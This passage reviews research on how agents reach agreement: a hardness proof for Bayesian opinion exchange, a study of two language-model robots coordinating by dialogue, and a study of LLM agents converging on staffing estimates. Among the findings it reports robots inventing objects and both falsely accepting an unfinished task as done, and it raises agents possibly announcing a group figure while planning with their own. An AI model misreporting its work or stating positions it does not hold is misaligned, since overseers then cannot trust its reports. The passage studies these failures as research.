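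Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, prove that no efficient way of working out the agents' answers is likely to work in every network. In their model, each agent receives one private clue about a yes-or-no question, then tells its neighbours in every round which answer it considers more likely. The first two rounds are easy, because an agent only has to add up independent clues. By the third round, finding an agent's answer is NP-hard. Over many rounds it becomes PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Even telling whether the agent should be almost certain of yes or almost certain of no is just as hard, so approximating its belief doesn't help.

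Such agents eventually agree if every agent can influence every other. The best known limit on the number of rounds for *n* agents is *n* × 2^*n*, or about 21 million for 20 agents, and nobody knows whether it could be much lower. Hązła and colleagues suggest that the computation required may help explain why honest people disagree. But their proof uses specially designed networks, and they mention a model in which uncertainty follows a bell curve, agents state their full beliefs, and everything can be computed quickly. The result rules out a single method that is fast on every network, but there could still be a fast method for a particular supplier and its hauliers.

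### Household robots that talk

Language-model agents don't follow these protocols, but researchers have measured how conversation affects their knowledge. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) started two simulated robots in different rooms of a house. Each robot kept a private map of the rooms, furniture and objects it had seen. A typical task was to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. Both robots could carry things, but only one could clean, fill or switch on an object.

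Each robot had its own language model. In some runs the robots couldn't communicate. In others they could send a message instead of acting, and in the rest they could send messages without giving up an action. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also varied the prompt, either telling the robots to send messages sparingly or encouraging them to talk. They counted a conflict whenever both robots chose the same action on the same object at the same time.

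The overlap between the robots' maps is the number of things on both maps divided by the number on at least one. The first measurement used only what each robot had seen, and the second added everything its partner had mentioned. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Communication | Tasks completed | Decisions in conflict | Overlap in things seen | Overlap in things seen or heard of |
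|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Messages take a turn | 52.9% | 1.5% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Messages take a turn, talking encouraged | 47.1% | 0.0% | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Messages are free | 41.2% | 22.4% | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Messages are free, talking encouraged | 39.2% | 1.4% | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Talking almost eliminated conflicts but made the robots worse at their tasks. Conflicts and task completion also fell with two other models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Across the three models, messages that took a turn reduced conflicts by 41 to 93 percentage points and the share of completed tasks by 5 to 37 points. Messages that took no turn didn't help, so the lost turns can't be the main reason the robots completed fewer tasks.

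Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame the content of the messages. When sending a message used up a turn, the robots mentioned objects or places 511 times. In 337 of these mentions (66%), neither robot had seen the object or place. Only 59 (12%) told the listener about something that the speaker had seen and the listener hadn't. Conversation did help in the pineapple task, where the robots completed a third of the goals in silence and all of them when one told the other where it had put the pineapple. In another task, both robots came to accept that they had finished when they hadn't, and they completed nothing.

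The fall in overlap is weaker evidence that the robots' beliefs moved apart. Silent robots saw nearly the whole house, so their maps were bound to match. The method also adds a mentioned object to the listener's map but not to the speaker's. If one robot invents a kettle and both then believe in it, the method counts their shared false belief as a difference. When each message took a turn, hearing from each other lowered the overlap by 0.15, but it raised the overlap by 0.19 when Dongre and Hakkani-Tür left out the invented objects.

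The maps come from the simulator's records and the text of the messages. Nobody asked the robots what they believed, and a robot may have ignored what its partner told it. The study therefore measured each robot's actions and what it had a chance to learn, but not its beliefs.

The sample size is also unclear. The paper gives it as 80 tasks in one place and 100 in another, but a success rate of 70.6% isn't possible with either number if each task either succeeds or fails. All five rates in the table are consistent with 51 tasks. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may invent fewer objects.

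### Staffing decisions with and without reasons

*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Jin Gao, 2026), a study with newer models, comes close to a practical version of the two coins. Gao gave groups of agents a staffing problem and varied what they could tell each other. The agents ran in separate containers and communicated through A2A, the standard the planning and routing agents use.

In the first task, four agents received the same description of the work in three roles, which let them calculate how many workers each role normally needed. Each agent also received one private fact about the following week. Over ten rounds, they sent each other their estimates, either alone, with an explanation, or with a fixed sentence that contained no facts.

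Suppose a role normally needs 10 workers and each of the four facts adds two. Because each agent knows one fact, they all start with an estimate of 12 and agree at once, but the right answer is 18. Unlike the agents with the coins, these agents could work out the answer from one another's estimates. An agent that knows the normal figure is 10 and sees three others say 12 can infer that each of them has a reason to add two. An ideal Bayesian would do this without being told the reasons.

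In the second task, six agents had overlapping facts. Two of the agents had descriptions of the same contract in different units, and the group should count that contract only once. Another fact cancelled a contract that the group might otherwise include.

Gao tested six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude families, with 240 runs for each row of the table. A group was accurate if its median estimate was within one worker of the right answer for every role. It agreed if its highest and lowest estimates for each role were no more than one worker apart.

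| Task and messages | Accurate | Agreed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts, with explanations | 92.1% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Separate facts, numbers only | 3.3% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Separate facts, numbers and a fixed sentence | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Overlapping facts, with explanations | 68.3% | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Overlapping facts, numbers only | 0.8% | 15.8% | 0.4% |
| Overlapping facts, numbers and a fixed sentence | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

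Without explanations, the agents almost never found the right answer, even though the numbers contained enough information for some inferences. Gao requested low reasoning effort throughout, so the models might infer more if they reasoned for longer. In the second task, 37 of the 240 groups that exchanged only numbers agreed on a wrong answer, and a tester that checked only for agreement would have passed them.

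Conversely, with explanations, 72 of the 240 groups in the second task had an accurate median although their members still disagreed. The average for all six models hides a large difference between them. Claude Sonnet and Opus 5.5 were both accurate and in agreement in 78 of 80 runs, compared with 14 of 160 for the other four models. Since Gao used eight versions of each task and repeated each five times, the percentages describe these particular problems better than they describe staffing decisions in general.

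In the first task, the share of groups that were both accurate and in agreement rose from 37% after the second round to 92% after the tenth. In the second task, 193 of the groups that gave explanations were accurate at some point, but 37 of these later lost the right answer at least once, though some recovered it. A tester that looks at only one round may therefore see a group doing unusually well or badly.

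Gao also checked whether agents were following the facts or copying each other. In the first task with explanations, agents changed their estimates 1,118 times. Of these changes, 52% were only towards the answer implied by the facts the agents had seen, 4% were only towards the other agents' estimates, and 43% were towards both. Outright copying seems to have been rare, but the 43% could include a good deal of it.

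The study measured only the positions that the agents stated to the group. An agent could announce the group's figure and still plan with its own, like the routing agent that answers from one list and plans from another. A researcher could check for this by asking each agent privately, after the discussion, how many workers the group would need if the customer restored the cancelled contract. An agent could work this out only if it had understood the others' facts rather than just adopted their number.
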